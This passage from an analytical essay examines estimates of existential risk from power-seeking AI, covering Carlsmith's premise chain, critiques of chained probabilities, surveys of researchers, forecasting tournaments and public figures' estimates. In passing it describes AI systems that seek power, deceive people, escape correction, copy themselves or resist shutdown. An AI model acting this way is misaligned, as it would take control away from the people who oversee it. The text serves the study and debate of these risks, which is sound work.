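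Garfinkel differs from the pessimists mainly on alignment. He thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for AI that doesn't seek power. Lifland's total is 74 times as high as Garfinkel's, and the largest part of that gap comes from a fivefold difference on premise 3. Wallace was also fairly optimistic about this premise, because he suspected that people couldn't build such a system without understanding its goals quite well.

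The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about premises 1 to 3 and much less worried about the rest. They expected AI to become powerful and be hard to align, but thought people would contain it. Aschenbrenner similarly expected rival AI systems, better computer security and control over chips to make mistakes fairly easy to correct, unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems deceived people for a long time.

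Some of the disagreement over premise 6 is about values. Aschenbrenner thought that AI that escaped correction might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones. Tarsney thought it plausible that people ought to have given such systems power anyway. Neither view makes disempowerment less likely. Without premise 6, Aschenbrenner's total doubles to 1% and Tarsney's rises to 4.4%.

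Thorstad's estimate is about one in five million. He wanted a stronger positive case for instrumental convergence, which he critiques in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and he doubted any disempowerment would be permanent. The estimate stays near zero even if one of his two smallest figures is far too low. Raising premise 3 from 0.1% to Carlsmith's 40% gives 0.009%, raising premise 5 to 40% instead gives 0.002%, and raising both gives 0.7%.

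Thorstad's 0.1% for premise 3 looks hard to defend now that a company has released a model with slightly worse alignment because its staff found it more usable. Nothing so far comes close to testing his 0.5% for premise 5, which depends on whether people could recover from a large loss of control. But the two figures may not be independent. If AI tends to seek power more strongly than Thorstad expects, it may also be harder to stop than he thinks.

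### Whether a disaster would serve as a warning

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He used a shorter, three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says even this was probably too low. He expects that AI able to think deeply enough could invent weapons that kill everyone, such as tiny self-copying machines, and that most of the difficulty lies in the thinking.

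Soares also expects people to waste any warning they get. He argues that governments have not managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though its benefits are doubtful and only a handful of academics defend it, whereas AI has enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had large effects on nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb data centres.

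Soares agreed that a disaster like that might change policy. He doubts it will happen, because the AI would have to be capable enough to kill millions but not everyone. This is a good reply if AI quickly goes far beyond human ability. It is weaker for a population of roughly human-level copies, which could stay within that range for years while still needing people to run the power stations.

### Whether long chains pull estimates down

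Soares objects to the method as well as the figures. People who want to sound reasonable tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%. If they give each of n steps about 50%, the total is

1 ÷ 2ⁿ

Multiplying six probabilities of 50% gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. He worries that Carlsmith's 5% comes mostly from this effect, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

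The number of steps explains less of their disagreement than this suggests. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises and still got about 5%. When Soares gave quick figures for all six premises, he got 69%. Changing the number of premises therefore changed each estimate only a little, and the gap between them stayed large. Getting below 0.1% would take ten steps at 50% each, so a near-zero total from six steps must include some figures well below 50%.

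A more serious problem is not adjusting the later probabilities enough for what we would learn if the earlier steps happened. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes this criticism of a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger put the risk at 2.6% by multiplying a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people don't shut the AI down after near misses, and an 80% chance that it can then defeat humanity.

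A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, in which case both ordinary training and better methods are sure to work. Otherwise it is hard, and each fails 60% of the time. Each therefore fails 30% of the time overall. If ordinary training fails, alignment must be hard, so the better methods then fail 60% of the time, and the chance that both fail is 18%. Multiplying the two overall failure rates would give only 9%. The same doubling would raise the blogger's total to 5.2%. He says he took the earlier failures into account, but Harms doubts that he did so fully.

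A chain can also miss other routes to the same disaster:

risk = P(all the steps happen) + P(they don't all happen) × P(disaster anyway)

Harms mentions routes that Carlsmith's premises leave out, including people using AI to commit atrocities, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of control without any revolt. Carlsmith accepted that his 5% was a lower bound for the risk from power-seeking AI, but he doubted that as much as half of it lay outside his premises. If he was right, the missing routes would at most double his original estimate, to about 10%.

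The six probabilities in Kokotajlo's review multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Part of the superforecasters' gap may come from using medians, because medians from different people don't have to multiply to the median of their overall estimates.

### Chains that end in survival

Soares suggests testing the method by building a chain for the good outcome. Perhaps humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers work on it seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound reasonable might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Lifland makes a related complaint that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether particular AI systems would disempower people, when lasting safety requires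 that none of the many companies and governments ever releases one that would.

Carlsmith answers that people might survive without all three of Soares's conditions. For example, a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. That is right, but disaster could equally happen without every condition in a chain that leads to it. If one chain gives a 5% chance of disaster and another gives a 22.5% chance of survival, the remaining 72.5% covers futures that neither chain describes. The total risk is about 12% if a tenth of those futures end badly, and about 41% if half do. A person who writes out both chains can see how much of their estimate depends on cases they haven't thought about.

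*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive: science fails to produce extremely powerful AI, people ban it, its goals keep it from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail, so the risk is calculated by multiplying a chain of probabilities, as in estimates that list the steps to disaster. If each way has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones fail, the risk is 6.25%. With 90% each it is 0.01%, and with 10% each it is 66%.

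Cappelen and colleagues think the 0.01% case is unreasonable because each of these routes faces challenges. They point out that if there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI emerges, keeping the risk below 5% requires at least 75% confidence that good goals or human oversight will prevent a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a near-zero estimate would require more than 99.5% confidence. However, they consider the next few thousand years, which leaves far more time for something to go wrong than Carlsmith's deadline of 2070.

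Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that they have not shown that high confidence in AI's goals is unreasonable. Countries also put some people's welfare above others' and come into conflict, but this alone is no reason to expect them to destroy humanity. A convincing case would need to explain how a conflict with AI would lead to destruction. If this persuades someone that the chance of good goals saving us is 90% rather than 50%, and the other three layers stay at 50%, the risk falls from 6.25% to 1.25%. To bring the total risk close to zero, the chance for that layer would have to be above 99%.

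### Vivid stories

The opposite worry is that spelling out a chain of events makes it too believable. A story in which an AI steals money, hires a laboratory and releases a virus may seem more likely than the claim that an AI causes a disaster. It can't be, because every case in which the story happens is also a case in which an AI causes a disaster. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The standard correction is to multiply the probabilities of the steps, and Carlsmith defends doing so for arguments that really do require many separate things to happen.

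Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), stories about future AI can become more detailed than the evidence warrants, and each step needs its own evidence. For example, research on power grids can show how a failure spreads, but not that humanity could never recover from it.

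Chains can exaggerate the risk in another way. Harms imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years, and who gives each year a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival. This implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century. That total mostly reflects how many periods the person divided the century into, because they never considered what would be dangerous about a particular year such as 2093.

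Neither bias shows which estimates are wrong. A sensible check is to estimate the overall probability directly, then from a short chain of steps and from a long one, and to look for the reason if the results differ. Small differences may not be worth pursuing, since Carlsmith's estimate could change tenfold with his mood.

### Fifty systems or fifty copies

A probability for "alignment failure" also depends on how many separate chances there are to fail. If each of n independent systems fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

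1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 50 systems each have an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 39%. If the 50 are identical copies that share any flaw from training, the chance stays at 1%. Real systems fall between these extremes.

Whether independent systems or copies are more dangerous depends on how much harm a single rogue system can do. Suppose one rogue system among 50 has a 1% chance of disempowering people, because the other 49 help to stop it, while 50 rogue copies have a 30% chance. The total risk is then similar, at about 0.4% for the independent systems and 0.3% for the copies. But Harms raises the possibility that a single system could hold humanity hostage with a weapon that kills everyone. If one rogue system were as dangerous as 50, the total risk would be 12% for the independent systems and still 0.3% for the copies.

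A balance of power among many AI systems offers protection only if defence is easier than attack. If a single failure could be fatal, each of 50 independent systems would need a chance of failing below 0.002% to keep the chance of any failure below 0.1%.

### Averaging over models

Doubt about a calculation limits how low a risk estimate can reasonably go, just as doubt about the philosophical objections does. Someone who gives 90% weight to a model that puts the risk at 0.01%, and 10% to one that puts it at 20%, should estimate the risk at about 2%, the weighted average. Nearly all of that 2% comes from the second model, which they think is probably wrong. To keep their estimate below 0.1%, they would have to give the second model less than about 0.45% weight.

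This is a powerful argument against near-zero estimates, but it is fair only if the two models answer the same question. The superforecasters gave 1% for catastrophe by 2070 from all six of Carlsmith's premises. They gave 6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. Averaging these estimates would make no sense, because they cover different periods and the second assumes AGI.

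The low estimate must also leave out doubts about the reasoning behind it. If a person reached 0.01% after allowing for the chance that the pessimists are right, adding 10% trust in the pessimists counts the same doubt twice. Carlsmith dislikes assigning probabilities to his own probabilities for a similar reason. It is hard to say what it would mean to have a 50% chance that one's estimate should exceed 80%. He prefers to ask what he would probably conclude after more thought.

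Most importantly, the 10% trust placed in the alarming model has to be justified. Otherwise anyone could raise the estimate of any risk to 2% by inventing a frightening theory and giving it the same trust. A record of good predictions could justify that trust, and so could an argument that survives criticism. Disagreement among experts justifies some trust in each side, but not necessarily equal trust. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters after seeing their figures, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and partly because their record on such long-range questions is less proven.

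Trust in each model should then change with the evidence. Suppose the reassuring model gave a certain kind of serious AI incident a 5% chance of happening by now, and the alarming one gave it 50%. If one has happened, trust in the alarming model rises from 10% to 53%, and the estimate rises from 2% to about 10.5%. If none has, trust falls to about 5.5% and the estimate to 1.1%. This only works if both sides say in advance what they expect. If the alarming model could explain any outcome equally well, trust in it would stay at 10% and the estimate at 2%, whatever happened.

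## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and public estimates

Most people who have estimated the risk from AI gave a single figure in response to a survey, a forecasting tournament or a journalist's question. Few calculated it by multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises. Their answers are hard to compare because some questions concern extinction, others also count permanent disempowerment, and others cover any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

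### The newest panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025 with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. In one early round, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

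In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two possible futures:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
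| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For someone who accepts steps 1 to 4 of the second species argument, the relevant figures are those for rapid progress, but they are not estimates of disempowerment. A terrorist could use AI to design a virus that kills a tenth of humanity, even if no AI had aims of its own. AI could also take control of the future without killing anyone.

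Combining the two rows into one estimate would require a probability for each future, which the panel may not have given. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each scenario as the best description of events, which is different from asking how likely each scenario is. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* points out that someone who was 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose slow progress should answer 30%.

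Superforecasters gave a median 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

Risk estimates can vary greatly with the definition of a disaster. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) charts a survey in which 272 experts put the chance of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That is more than 20 times the LEAP experts' figure for 2030 with rapid progress, probably largely because many events short of a billion deaths can count as catastrophic.

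Estimates also depend on who takes part. In February 2026, 59 people at an event on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* noted that the group was "heavily selected" for shared beliefs. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before the talks began. People who think the danger is negligible seldom attend such events. Growiec and Prettner report that on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, the average estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

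Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models to estimate this risk. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than people give. This agreement is weak evidence of the actual risk, because the models learned from human writing that includes earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters.

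### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known estimate from AI researchers comes from a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who received it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Two similar versions of the question had medians of 5% and 10%.

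About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited took part. If all the rest would have answered below 5%, only about 8% of those invited (half of 15%) would have given 5% or more.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to reject this worst case. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so worried specialists did not produce the result. But this also makes the 5% less impressive as a forecast, since many respondents had barely considered the subject.

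Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction.

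A question's wording can affect estimates even more than the order of questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but some may also write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but worth mentioning".

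Other surveys did not collect probability estimates. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes asking more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Most did not name extinction, but this is compatible with a 5% estimate, because a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about scams that are already happening. The survey had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which someone could want whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

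In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, and that views of the risk depended partly on this exposure. This may be because learning the arguments makes people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to learn them.

### The 2022 tournament

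From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* sets out the results, in which "catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain:

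| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 differed about eightfold. Individual estimates varied far more. Excluding the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

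The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is low but not near zero, and it is low partly because they doubted that AI would become very capable. When they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimates more than quadrupled, to above 1.5%. This is close to the 1% that a later group of superforecasters gave when they reviewed Carlsmith's premises.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought, but it can't correct a mistake that the whole group makes.

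### A long debate that changed few minds

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, tested whether the tournament's participants had needed more time to argue. They brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

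The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had moved much towards the other's view, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point. Tests like Palisade's, in which models copied themselves between deliberately insecure computers, are therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

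The sceptics and the concerned group agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether disaster would come this century, and a sceptic with a low estimate for 2100 may still think AI is dangerous in the longer term.

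### The reasons people give in public

People who argue about AI in public rarely spend 80 hours with their opponents, but they disagree about similar things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technology leaders. Of the conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers compared them in pairs and identified root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others:

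| Type of claim | Share of the claims speakers made | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers mostly agreed that extinction would be terrible and often agreed about current AI. They disagreed about what AI would become and what would happen as a result. Koçak and colleagues note a similar pattern in the long debate between sceptics and concerned experts.

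Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and founder of the company AMI Labs, expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures. He thinks that if a hostile AI tried to manipulate someone, for example, the person's own AI assistant would block it like a spam filter. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more, and people would get no second chance.

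The spam filter is a weak comparison if one mistake could be fatal, because a filter that lets through one message in a thousand is still good. But Yampolskiy's argument is that control can't be guaranteed. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand forever either, yet the chance that it falls this year may be tiny. To get from "control can't be perfect" to his very high estimate, he has to show that failures are both likely and unrecoverable.

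These are the reasons podcast guests chose to give, which may not be why they first formed their views. Still, the models seem to have recorded the arguments faithfully, since two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked.

### The forecasters' record on AI progress

The superforecasters did badly on the AI predictions that can now be checked. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by July 2025, when it did so. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* calls this severe underestimation. For several advances that have since happened, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

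This comparison somewhat favors the experts because it covers only advances that happened, so a person who gave 100% to every prediction would get a perfect score. The experts were also surprised by these advances, which they had given only about a one in four chance. More worried forecasters have also had successes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research.

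Underestimating progress is mainly a mistake about timing. The superforecasters doubted that AGI would come by 2070, but they gave a low probability of extinction even on the assumption that it would.

However, timing can also affect how dangerous AI is. LEAP's median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued that rapid progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. A forecaster who expected decades of preparation, and now expects AGI 20 years sooner, would therefore need to revise their risk estimate too.

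Superforecasters earn their reputation mostly on questions about the next year or two, where expecting little change often works well. If that habit made them miss rapid AI progress, it could also make them miss a rapid loss of control. This is a reason to trust their 0.38% estimate less, but not to replace it with 20%, because predicting a test score correctly doesn't show that someone can predict whether AI will seek power.

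The share of LEAP experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% in the first round to 53% in the eighth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Public estimates and the interests behind them

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The estimate that drew most attention came from his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Common Dreams reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, but added that "the risk from present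 models is low". He had also written the earlier essay, published under the name evhub, that called current models fairly well aligned.

Hubinger's figure is high even beside other worried experts'. LEAP's median expert gave 5% by 2050 with rapid progress, for a disaster that need kill only a tenth of humanity. The range among well-known people is wider still:

| Person | Position | Public estimate |
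|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI pioneer | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX | About 20% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety | Above 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Above 95% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | 99.99% |

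These people do not all mean the same thing by "disaster", and few give a date. Hinton told CNN in August that anyone who offers such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

Writers often cite LeCun as the leading example of a near-zero estimate, and Growiec and Prettner put his position below 0.01%. But his comparison with nuclear war allows for a higher estimate. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, so an event one-tenth as likely would have a 0.4% chance. Blair Fix's estimate of "precisely zero" is a much clearer example.

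Other warnings include no number. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The public seems to share some of this concern. In a poll that month, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

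Almost everyone in this debate has a reason to lean one way. LeCun runs an AI company, which public fear and strict regulation could hurt. Hubinger's profession exists because AI might be dangerous, and his warning implies that his employer is building something extraordinarily powerful. Amodei sells the technology he warns about. Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Hendrycks have built much of their careers on the danger and would find it awkward to conclude that it was small. Superforecasters would look foolish if they predicted the end of the world and it didn't happen.

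Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by distracting people from the harm AI does now. This may explain some companies' statements, but it doesn't fit Coxon well, because he gave up his job and urged people not to trust his former employers. A person's interests are a reason to check their argument more carefully, but they can't show which estimate is right, particularly when some interests favour high estimates and others favour low ones.

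### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should not rely on any of these probabilities. As Shendruk quotes them, forecasters "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, and an engineer can calculate from physics when a beam will break. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no established theory of it, so forecasters rely on personal judgment. Taking the median of a thousand such judgments adds no knowledge and hides the disagreement among them.

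A good record on other questions helps less than it seems. Suppose one forecaster gives every unlikely disaster a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of n independent disasters happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by

(0.999 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ

If one forecaster gives each of a series of possible disasters a 1% chance and a second gives each 0.1%, about 330 of them must fail to occur before the evidence favours the second forecaster by 20 to 1. A forecaster can therefore predict elections and wars very well without anyone knowing whether their 1% should have been 0.1%, and that difference is the one that matters for near-zero estimates.

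This criticism applies to reassuring numbers too. If these methods can't support an estimate of 10%, they can't support one of 0.01% either, and LeCun's confidence has no better foundation than Hubinger's alarm. The surveys are still useful for showing, more modestly, that there is no consensus among people who work on AI that the danger is negligible.

AI Impacts replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, because every policy is an implicit bet on the future. A rule that reduces a risk is worth its cost only if

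probability of disaster > cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × harm)

Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive, while declining to estimate the risk, is acting as if the probability were below that.

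The reply does not cover every refusal to give a number. The government might doubt that the rule would work, or fear that it would put dangerous power in the hands of a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would help across a wide range of estimates. Better computer security, for example, is worth paying for to stop ordinary criminals, even if no AI ever tries to copy itself. But stopping the development of frontier AI would cost far more than $10 billion and delay new medicines, so that decision depends heavily on whether the risk is nearer to 0.01% or 10%.
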